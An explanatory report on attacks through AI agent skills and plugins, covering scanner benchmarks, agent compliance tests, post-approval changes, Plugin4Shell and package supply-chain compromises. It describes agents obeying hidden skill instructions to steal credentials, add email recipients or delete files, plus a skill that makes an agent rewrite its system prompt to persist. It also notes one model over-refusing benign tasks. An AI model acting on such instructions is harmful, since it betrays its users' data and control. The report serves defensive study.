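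VirusTotal does far better on the 703 real attacks alone, catching 87.9% of them, because 86.6% of those skills delivered malware and two accounts had published 81% of the collection. It caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. A marketplace that chose its scanner using attacks from one large campaign would be well protected against that campaign, but perhaps not against the next. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) addresses a related problem with a test that uses skills from sources excluded from the detectors' training data.

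Guo and colleagues combined Sentry's full scanner with tools made for ordinary software packages and for prompt injection, but no combination improved its overall score. They argue that each added tool examines only part of a skill, while the evidence of an attack often lies in how the parts fit together. For example, a calculator skill that asks for a password is suspicious, even though the same request would be normal in a login skill.

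*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with 91 malicious tasks and 50 benign ones. Ten malicious tasks use real skills from ClawHub, and the other 81 use popular skills to which the researchers added an attack. They chose the attacks to cover 16 kinds of harm, including data theft and tampering with settings, not to match how often each kind occurs in a marketplace. The benign tasks also need powerful abilities, such as controlling a browser, so a scanner can't score well by flagging every skill that has them.

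| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 91 | Benign skills flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| MalBench, pattern rules only | 31 | 7 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, pattern rules only | 26 | 5 |
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |

The best judge used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, so its advantage probably comes from its instructions. Zhuang and colleagues based those instructions on their own analysis of attacks on agents and also built the test, so the judge might do worse on attacks that someone else designed. VirusTotal's zero may understate what it can catch, because the researchers made the tasks safe to run by replacing dangerous destinations with harmless ones, which left fewer known malicious addresses for it to match.

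Evidence from running a skill can reduce false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent try 80 malicious and 60 benign skills in a sandbox that blocked dangerous steps and recorded them. Given only a skill's content, their language-model system caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 benign ones. When it also had the sandbox record, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Adding the results of pattern rules raised the number caught to 68 with no extra false alarms.

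Pattern rules alone did badly in that test. A large collection of rules in YARA, a format for describing malware, produced an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one. The number of alerts was a poor indicator of whether a skill was malicious, perhaps because some benign skills contain a lot of code.

A scanner's catch rate means little without the false-positive rate from the same settings. Cisco's pattern rules caught 29% of the malicious skills in *AgentTrap*, 36% in *MalSkillBench* and 91% in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. But in that last test, a single alert counted as a positive result, and the rules flagged 55% of benign skills, compared with about 10% in the other two.

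### How many flags are right

For a marketplace's reviewers, a scanner's precision matters more than either rate alone, because it determines how many honest skills they have to read for each attack they find. As with Liu and colleagues' 99.6%, a precision measured in a test can be far too high for a marketplace, where malicious skills are rarer. The formula uses the prevalence *p* (the share of all skills that are malicious), the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*:

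precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The term *ps* is the share of all skills that are malicious and flagged, and (1 − *p*)*f* is the share that are harmless and flagged. The best judge in *AgentTrap* has *s* = 80/91, or 87.9%, and *f* = 2/50, or 4%.

In a marketplace with 65,175 skills, the size of ClawHub in June, about 104 would be malicious at the 0.16% prevalence from Liu and colleagues' count. The judge would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 2,600 other skills, so about 3% of its flags would be right. If the prevalence were 11.9%, as Koi found during ClawHavoc, the judge would catch about 6,800 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 2,300 others, so about 75% of its flags would be right.

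This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates in the test would hold in a real marketplace, which nobody has shown. A marketplace contains a different mix of attacks, and its harmless skills may be easier or harder to recognize. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on two mistakes in 50 skills. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 13.7%, so the precision at the lower prevalence could be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

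The same formula gives very different results for other scanners:

| Scanner and test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.16% | Precision at 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, *AgentTrap* | 87.9% | 4.0% | 3% | 75% |
| Sentry, full, *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Judge with rules and sandbox, Truong-Le and colleagues | 85.0% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 58% |
| VirusTotal, *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 97% |

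Sentry's full scanner catches the most attacks but would give reviewers an overwhelming number of false alarms. VirusTotal would give them a short list but miss most of the attacks in that test. A marketplace might reasonably block skills automatically when VirusTotal flags them and use a language-model judge only to choose which skills people review. For half of the judge's flags to be correct at the lower prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.14%, or one benign skill in 700. A test with 50 benign skills is far too small to show a rate that low.

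A second check can help because malicious skills are more common among those the first check has flagged. If the sandbox system of Truong-Le and colleagues examined only the skills that the best judge had flagged, about 26% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious at the lower prevalence. Together, the two checks would catch about 75% of the attacks. These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because both rely on language models reading the same instructions.

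Someone deciding whether to install a skill needs to know how often an unflagged skill is malicious. With the best judge, about one in 5,000 unflagged skills is malicious at the lower prevalence and one in 60 at the higher. During a large campaign, a user who installs many skills could easily install a malicious one that the judge missed.

### What agents do with a malicious skill

A malicious skill that gets past the scanner does harm only if an agent carries out its instructions. *AgentTrap* tests whether agents do so by giving them an ordinary request, such as editing a presentation, and installing a skill that hides an attack in its normal steps. Zhuang and colleagues defined a successful attack in advance. They ran every model in their own minimal host and some in a commercial host as well.

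| Model | Host | Attack carried out, of 91 | Attack blocked | Attack not reached, no evidence or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal | 55 | 0 | 36 |
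| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | Minimal | 48 | 1 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Minimal | 58 | 1 | 32 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 | 11 |

The agents carried out between 19% and 82% of the attacks. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, they rarely blocked one, and many attacks failed only because the agent never reached the harmful step. Agents were especially likely to comply when the attack resembled routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. The table leaves out two runs with OpenClaw, which Zhuang and colleagues consider unreliable because the models did not work stably with it.

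Successful and blocked attacks both nearly doubled when Sonnet ran in Claude Code instead of the minimal host, probably because Sonnet reached the harmful step more often. Of the attacks it either carried out or blocked, it carried out 36% in the minimal host and 37% in Claude Code, so the more capable host did not make it noticeably better at resisting them.

Sonnet was overly defensive on five of the 50 benign tasks in the minimal host. No model in the test, including Sonnet, made this mistake in Claude Code.

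An earlier experiment, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), used more blatant attacks. It inserted harmful instructions into otherwise normal skills and paired them with user requests, for 202 combinations. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as deleting the whole file system. Agents carried out 8.5% of these with Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the highest.

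Haiku's result contrasts sharply with *AgentTrap*, in which a Claude Haiku model carried out 72 of 91 attacks in Claude Code. Zhuang and colleagues don't give its version number, so it may not be the same model, but the kind of attack probably matters more. A model can refuse to delete every file just by recognizing a dangerous command, whereas an extra email recipient is harmful only if the user didn't want it.

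*Skill-Inject* also includes ambiguous instructions like this. One is to back up every edited document to an outside server, which would be fine if the user's company ran the server. Without any policy on such actions, agents followed between 41% and 79% of the ambiguous instructions, though not all of those cases were clearly mistakes. When Schmotz and colleagues added a policy that explicitly prohibited the action, the average rate across three models fell from 46.8% to 26.1%.

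Language models that screened the skills before use approved 88% to 99% of the clean ones and caught most of the altered ones. But most of the models still advised against the skill when a policy explicitly allowed the backup. A company that relied on them would lose skills it had deliberately approved.

Agents were also more likely to cause harm when the harmful code was in a separate script. Attacks with ambiguous instructions succeeded 71.8% of the time with a separate script and 53.8% of the time when everything was in SKILL.md. In many cases, the model ran the script without reading it. A host could reduce this risk by having the agent read each script before running it, although it might still miss the attack.

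Success rates from single attempts also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of the plainly harmful instructions in single runs. When the researchers tried each instruction at five positions in the file, at least one attempt succeeded for 66.7% of the instructions they tested.

All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *AgentTrap* doesn't report what the agents did with the 11 malicious skills that its best judge missed. Multiplying the judge's miss rate by an agent's compliance rate may well understate the risk, because that assumes the two failures are independent, and an instruction that looks like ordinary work to the judge can look the same to the agent.

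## Skills that change after they were approved

A skill can change after a reviewer or scanner has examined it, and an agent may use the changed version weeks later. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this weakness "checked once, trusted forever". One of its examples is a host that verifies a package's signature at installation and relies on that result for every later use.

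Suppose a reviewer approves the `overdue-invoices` skill on Monday. By Friday, the agent could be following different instructions for any of three reasons. Someone may have rewritten a web page about ledger formats that SKILL.md links to. The author may have published a new version of the skill. Or the author may have given up their GitHub account, and a stranger may now be publishing from the same address. A rewritten page is the hardest to notice because the skill's own files haven't changed.

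### A link to a page that changes

AIR Security, the company that later described TrojanPony, tested this weakness in June 2026 with its own skill, `brand-landingpage`, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill's files contained no malicious code. They instructed the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as authoritative and to handle any installation without bothering the user. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. But the documentation link led to a lookalike site that AIR controlled.

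AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's existing stars. AIR also advertised it on Instagram. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR then replaced the content behind the link. The new content only had the agent collect the user's email address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

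Hoppe independently checked part of this account. The pull request (the proposal to add the skill), its review and the skill were all on GitHub, and the skill was still there on September 23, three months after AIR revealed the test. This confirms that the maintainers accepted a skill with a misleading link, but the figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR. In its September report, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR says the test "seized control" of those agents. Collecting an email address doesn't prove control, although an agent that followed the page once might well have followed a more harmful version.

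A scanner given Stitch's real address could have flagged the link before approval, but no scan of the files could have shown what the page would contain later.

A link can also become harmful when the skill's author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found that some placeholder domains, the web addresses authors use as examples, now redirect visitors to scams. These domains appear in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The sites hide the redirects from some visitors, and the researchers observed them on Macs, so a reviewer who opened the same address on another system might see nothing wrong. An example address does harm only if a person or an agent opens it, so the 349 skills shouldn't be counted as 349 attacks.

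An author can avoid the problem by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, where a reviewer can read it and a later comparison would reveal any change. But the copy goes out of date, and if the tool changes every few weeks, the agent may follow instructions that no longer work.

### An update from the publisher

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs described a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers published clones of real skills under similar names. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the clones stayed harmless while they gained installs. A reviewer who checked one in its first weeks would have had no reason to reject it. The attackers later added instructions to collect passwords, access tokens and cloud keys and send them to the attackers' servers.

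One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims. It is an especially poor guide to the number of victims here because people who installed a clone before the change received a harmless copy, which became dangerous only if they updated or reinstalled it. The number of downloads after the change would be more useful.

Zenity also found skills designed to stay on the user's machine. One instructed the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another silently replaced skill-creator, Anthropic's tool for testing skills, with an imitation. Hundreds of empty package names were already reserved, apparently for future attacks.

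Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The removals support the claim that the skills were harmful, but they don't show how many people lost anything. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that anyone who had already installed one of the skills must remove it by hand. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

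A host that doesn't record which version of a skill the user approved can't distinguish an update from the original. According to Red Hat (2026), a user who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment. A malicious change there reaches everyone who installs the plugin before someone removes the change.

### A repository with a new owner

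Some marketplaces don't store the skills they list. For example, skills.sh lists GitHub addresses, and its installer downloads each skill from its address. If a developer renames a GitHub account, the old name can become free, and a stranger who registers it may be able to publish at the address the marketplace still lists. GitHub prevents this for repositories that have had enough downloads, but not for less popular ones.

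In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for skills exposed to this kind of takeover. For each abandoned repository with at least five stars, they registered the old account name and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository's name, without creating the repository. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and marketplaces listed 121 skills from them, 77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

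The 77 exposed skills were less than 0.1% of those listed on skills.sh. Half had 25 downloads or fewer, though one had 2,032. The true number of exposed skills is probably higher because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so left out repositories with fewer than five stars.

AIR reports a much larger number, saying that 925 skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Its September report doesn't make clear whether criminals took over these repositories or AIR's own researchers did so as a test, as they had with `brand-landingpage`. Holzbauer and colleagues independently confirm that such takeovers are possible, but they found no skill that an attacker had taken over, and they don't address the figure of 134,000 agents.

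The two figures also measure different things, so the difference between 121 and 925 is not evidence of growth. Holzbauer and colleagues counted skills that somebody could hijack in early 2026, while AIR later counted skills that somebody had hijacked.

ClawHub is much less exposed because it stores its own copy of each skill. If the author's GitHub account changes hands, the copy on ClawHub stays the same. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended this design to skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. While collecting their data, they found that 21,800 skills in the marketplaces' lists were no longer at the address given.

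### How a pin works

A pin records which version somebody approved, usually as a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a very different string. With SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while the hash of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as the approved one.

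Pinning a skill or plugin takes five steps:

1. A reviewer reads the files and approves them.
2. The marketplace stores the hash of the approved files beside the address of their repository.
3. When a user installs the plugin, the host downloads the files from that address.
4. The host computes the hash of the files it received.
5. If the two hashes differ, the host stops before it loads anything.

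The marketplace has to keep the hash where the plugin's publisher can't change it. If the hash were in the plugin's own repository, anyone who took over the repository could replace both the files and the hash.

Most coding agents download plugins with Git, the version-control system behind GitHub. Git gives each commit, or saved state of a project, a 40-character hash that depends on all the project's files and its history. A marketplace can therefore use this hash as the pin instead of computing its own.

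A pin protects only against changes to a skill's files. `brand-landingpage` would have passed all five steps because AIR never changed its files after the maintainers accepted them. A pin can't show that the approved version was safe, and neither can OpenClaw's digests.

The fifth step also requires deciding how to respond to a mismatch, which may be an attack or an ordinary update. OpenClaw repairs some broken plugin installations automatically but leaves any difference in a plugin's version or content for a person to review. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a skill can't change during a session without an operator's approval, and the changed skill must pass verification again before the next session.

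### Plugin4Shell

In May 2026, researchers at AIR discovered that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but didn't verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on September 17.

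*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line that reads the hash of the commit actually on disk after the download and stops the agent unless it matches the pin. A marketplace can't fully make up for the omission, because the comparison has to happen on the user's machine after the files arrive.

An attacker first needs control of a plugin's repository, whether by stealing an account, taking over an abandoned name or being the plugin's dishonest author. Pins exist mainly to protect users in these situations, and the flaw removed that protection. If automatic updates are on, the agent fetches the replaced code without the user clicking anything (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

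Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's claims about each product with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Fixed version | State in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Fixed, according to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; OpenAI's public list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None | No fix reported by AIR or found in GitHub's list of changes |
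| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to another in June |

Codex's vendor is the only one that has publicly confirmed its fix. The version number for the Claude Code fix is based on AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed the fix privately. GitHub's Copilot documentation still described a pinned plugin as safe from changes in its repository, although the flaw breaks that guarantee. By September 18, none of the four companies had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

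Users of Claude Code and Codex can protect themselves by updating. For the other two, Digital Matters recommends controlling who may add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins point to. A company could also keep its own copies of approved plugins, so an attacker would have to break into the company's repository instead of the author's.

### Programs built with a lockfile

The developer of a host with built-in typed tools faces a similar problem, because those tools usually depend on other people's packages. Most package managers solve it with a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in the program, including the packages that other packages need. An entry in a JavaScript project looks roughly like this, with the hash shortened:

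```json
"invoice-format": {
  "version": "2.4.1",
  "integrity": "sha512-Vn3kQ..."
}
```

When the developer builds the program, the package manager downloads version 2.4.1, computes its hash and stops the build if the hash doesn't match the one in the lockfile. The developer then ships a program that contains the package. If somebody publishes a hostile version 2.4.2 the next day, users' agents keep running 2.4.1 until the developer updates the lockfile, rebuilds the program and releases it.

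The check uses the same arithmetic as the one for a pinned plugin, but it only has to work on the developer's build machine. A pinned plugin has to be checked on every user's machine at each installation and update, and Plugin4Shell shows that four large vendors left that check out.

| What changes | Skill without a pin | Skill with a verified pin | Typed tool built with a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
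| A web page that the skill or tool reads | The agent gets the new content | The agent gets the new content | The agent gets the new content |
| The publisher releases a hostile version | It arrives with the next update | It waits until somebody approves a new pin | It waits until the developer ships a new build |
| A stranger takes over the source | The stranger's files arrive with the next update | The installation stops | The build stops |

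The first row is the same for all three because a typed tool can also read a page while the program runs. A function declared as `read_docs(url: string)` returns text of the correct type whatever the page contains. A lockfile doesn't help either if the developer locked a version that was already compromised, since the hash will match that version.

### Waiting before an update

Requiring a rebuild delays security fixes as much as it delays attacks. If a developer releases a new build once a month, users avoid a hostile package that appears and disappears within a week, but they may also run a known vulnerability for up to a month after its fix. With runtime loading, an automatic update can deliver either the fix or the hostile package within hours.

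Several tools now offer a compromise called a cooldown. They ignore a new version until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that somebody else will discover any attack first. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison summarizes programmer William Woodruff's argument for this approach. Researchers usually spot an attack on a popular package quickly, so the hostile version is often available for only a few hours. In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, it was available for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them.

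The sample has only ten attacks and leaves out any that nobody has discovered yet. Attacks that stay hidden for longer than a week are more likely to be missing, so a week's wait would probably stop fewer than eight in ten attacks overall.

There is better evidence on who uses cooldowns than on whether they work. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, added the feature in July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories over the next ten months and found that 135, or about 9%, had adopted it (*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026). Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 cases where they could identify one. Among package collections with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days.

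Tools may have influenced that choice more than any calculation of risk did. Of 75 adoptions made only for security, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks configuration files. In one repository, the developers had misnamed the setting, so the file appeared to set a four-day wait but delayed nothing. Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure whether adopters suffered fewer attacks.

A cooldown also delays fixes for ordinary vulnerabilities, meaning unintentional mistakes in packages that are already public. Datadog Security Labs notes that a cooldown offers no protection against these. Tanaka and colleagues cite Cox and colleagues (2015), who link outdated packages with higher security risk.

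Plugin4Shell shows that delaying an update briefly can add very little risk. Anthropic released the fixed version of Claude Code on June 16, and AIR published the flaw 93 days later. A user who waited a week to update would still have had the fix 86 days before the flaw was published. The same delay would be much riskier if attackers were already using the flaw. A tool can skip the wait for urgent fixes, but only if it can identify them. This one would have looked like any other update because it had no CVE number, advisory or mention in the release notes.

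*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection, that people who wait depend on others to install the new version first and discover the attack. If everybody waited seven days, some attacks might go unnoticed for seven days longer. The objection is weaker where security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, because they can discover an attack before it harms anyone. It is stronger for attacks that do nothing until a real user runs the package.

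Cooldowns probably work less well for skills than for ordinary packages. skills.sh still listed a TrojanPony skill months after that campaign began, so detection can take far longer than a week. The wait also has to restart with every version. Zenity's clones had been public for some time before they turned malicious, so a rule based only on a skill's age would have let the malicious update through immediately. In AIR's test, no new version appeared, so no waiting period would have started.

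### Chrome's rule on remote code

Google dealt with a similar problem in browser extensions. Under Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension platform, an extension must include the code it runs in the package that Google reviews. With narrow exceptions, it may not download a script later and run it, though it may still download data, such as a list of websites to block.

The rule makes a review more informative because the reviewer has all the code, but it doesn't prevent a hostile update. In December 2024, an attacker phished an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and used the access to publish a malicious version of its extension in Chrome's store. No published measurement seems to isolate the rule's effect on the number of malicious extensions. Isolating it would be hard because Google introduced the rule with other changes and phased out older extensions over several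 years.

A skill marketplace could copy part of the rule by rejecting skills that download programs and run them. That would block most of the "Data Thieves" that Liu and colleagues found, but also legitimate skills that install a package they need. The marketplace could allow those if they specified the package's exact version and hash.

Instructions are harder to restrict than code. A browser can safely let an extension download a list of websites because it never runs the list as code. An agent may follow instructions on any page it reads, so a ban on remote instructions would have to cover all of those pages. A host could instead let the agent read outside pages but require the user's approval before it installs anything recommended there. In AIR's test, the user could then have refused if the replaced page had contained an instruction to install something. An instruction to provide only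 an email address would have needed a separate rule about what the agent may send.

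## What a build-time check lets through

Building typed tools into a host keeps strangers' skills out of it, but the program can compile and still be dangerous. A function's author may be hostile, or the build may run malicious code from a third-party package. A parameter may accept harmful values, two tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and a tool may return text that contains a prompt injection.

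### Hostile code with correct types

Here is the declaration of a typed tool for sending mail:

```ts
declare function sendEmail(to: string, subject: string, body: string): Promise<Receipt>;
```

This declaration would be the same if the function also sent a copy of every message to a stranger. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark added attackers as hidden recipients of all the mail it sent. The email skill described earlier did similar harm, but a user could have read its instruction in SKILL.md, whereas a mail tool's schema doesn't show that the code adds recipients.

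Rust has one of the strictest type checkers in wide use, and attackers have published malicious Rust packages that pass it. Pearce (2025) describes two, `faster_log` and `async_println`, on crates.io, the public collection of Rust packages. Both were copies of a real logging library, and their logging worked. The attacker had changed the step that packs old log files so that it also searched them for the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets and sent any it found to an outside server. The added code ran only when somebody ran or tested the finished program, so watching the build would not have revealed the theft. The packages stayed on crates.io from May 25 to September 24, 2025, and had 7,181 and 1,243 downloads.

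Another pair, `evm-units` and `uniswap-utils`, lasted even longer, from April 2025 until December 2. Each had over 7,000 downloads, according to Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2025).

No other package on crates.io depended on any of these four, which suggests that they did limited damage, though private programs that used them wouldn't show up there. Harvey (2026), in *crates.io*, explains that the site's team stopped writing a blog post about each malicious package because the vast majority showed no evidence of real-world use.

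The best defense of typed registration here is that hostile code gets in only if the developer selects it. The developer chooses once for all users and can take time over the choice, whereas each marketplace user has to judge a stranger's skill alone. The logging packages relied on developers confusing their names with those of legitimate packages, which a careful developer can avoid. Some type systems can also restrict what a function does, which might expose a logging library that connects to the internet. But careful selection doesn't help if an attacker takes over a package that the developer already uses.

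### Builds that run other people's code

Before a compiler can check a program, a package manager has to fetch the packages the program uses, and some of those packages run their own code. On npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, a package can include a script that runs during installation. A Rust package can include a build script that runs before the package is compiled, and macros that run inside the compiler. Both can run even if the developer asks Rust's build tool only to check the types. A malicious package can steal passwords from the developer's machine before the type checker has finished.

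Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself), used npm's installation scripts. ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports that a first wave in September 2025 affected 180 repositories. The second wave, in November, was much larger. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm added two files to each package, along with a script that ran them before installation. *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government alert from New Zealand's NCSC, explains that the worm collected credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services, then infected other packages owned by the developer who had installed it.

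Counts of the second wave differ. The government alert gives almost 500 packages on November 25, while mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub* gives about 700 but counts packages and versions together. mnemonic also reports more than 25,000 GitHub repositories containing stolen data, but these belonged to hundreds of users, many of whom must have had dozens each. Datadog's estimate is more useful for counting victims. It found that the worm exposed data from over 500 GitHub users in more than 150 organizations, as a lower bound.

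Attackers also compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs access to hundreds of language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, they uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Both contained code that appears to have collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run in programs that never used LiteLLM. This put automated builds at risk, since they often start Python and hold credentials.

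LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that they ran in their automated builds. The attacker then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, did not add version 1.82.7 to its warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), until 12:30, so anyone who had checked only for 1.82.8 before then could have missed an infection. The safest course is to follow LiteLLM's advice and treat any unpinned installation between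 10:39 and 16:00 as possibly affected.

The reach of the LiteLLM attack is even less certain. Corgea (2026), a security company, repeats another source's estimate that about 434,000 automated builds and more than 2,500 organizations were exposed, but exposure doesn't mean that the attacker obtained anything.

On August 20, 2026, an attacker used a Rust build script to download malware. Goregaokar (2026) reports in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that somebody published new versions of three established packages, probably with their owner's stolen credentials. The new `arrayref` depended on `proc-macro1`, which contained the build script and whose name imitates the legitimate `proc-macro2`. The attacker had also withdrawn recent good versions of the affected packages, which makes a package manager more likely to choose the bad one unless a lockfile already names a good one.

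The Rust team learned about `proc-macro1` at 7:15 UTC, the same minute the malicious `arrayref` appeared. The other two packages were compromised about 20 minutes later, while the team was already dealing with the report. Benamou (2026), in *Compromised Rust crates on crates.io silently execute malware at build time*, reports about 245 million downloads for `arrayref`, but that number reflects the package's popularity, not installs of the malicious version.

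| Attack | When the malicious code ran | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|
| `faster_log` and `async_println`, 2025 | When the finished program ran | Four months |
| Shai-Hulud, second wave, November 2025 | Before installation | New infected versions appeared from November 21 to 24 |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | When Python started or the program loaded LiteLLM's proxy | 40 minutes or three hours, depending on the source |
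| `arrayref` and two others, August 2026 | During the build | 86 to 107 minutes |

The attacks on popular packages ended within hours or days, while little-used imitations lasted for months. A short delay before updating would therefore have avoided the LiteLLM and `arrayref` attacks but not `faster_log`.

Developers can also turn off npm's installation scripts, which would have stopped Shai-Hulud from starting that way, though some legitimate packages need them. They can also build programs on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or publishing keys. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program with its dependencies, were unaffected because the image used pinned versions.

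None of these attacks is a reason to prefer runtime loading, because a host that loads skills is itself built from packages. LiteLLM's developers list agent frameworks and MCP servers among the software that could have pulled in the malicious versions. A skill's script can also install packages, and it does so on each user's machine instead of once on the developer's. But a developer who ships a compromised build can infect every user of the host at once, including those who would never have installed a suspicious skill.

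### Parameters that accept too much

If a developer declares a customer's name, a file path and a command as strings, the compiler treats them as the same type, and the host's check when the tool is called will accept them too.

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a serious example in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer's desktop. One of its tools writes a file to a path that the model supplies. The code inserted that path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. In a shell, some characters end one command and start another, so an attacker who could influence the path could add their own commands. The commands ran inside a container, which limited the damage, but they had full control of that container. A type check would not catch this flaw, because the tool's schema correctly described the path as text.

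The same researchers scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws of this general kind by getting an agent to trigger each one. The count excludes tools that are meant to run any command, which are some of the most powerful. It also doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable, because a repository can have several flaws and the scan will have missed some.

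Previously disclosed flaws follow the same pattern. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 of them from 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation such as a command, a file or a database query, and 27 of those involved commands. Fixes took 37.3 days on average and changed 204 lines of code, and four of 41 fixed flaws were still exploitable.

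A valid schema doesn't show that a tool is safe. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 randomly drawn servers and found no fatal error in any schema. But 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations, which indicate to a host whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it.

Most schemas are also loose. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services. Only 7.5% listed the permitted values, and only 15.2% had any limit that a program could check. The researchers work for Monid, a company that sells access to such services, but this part of the study used a public collection.

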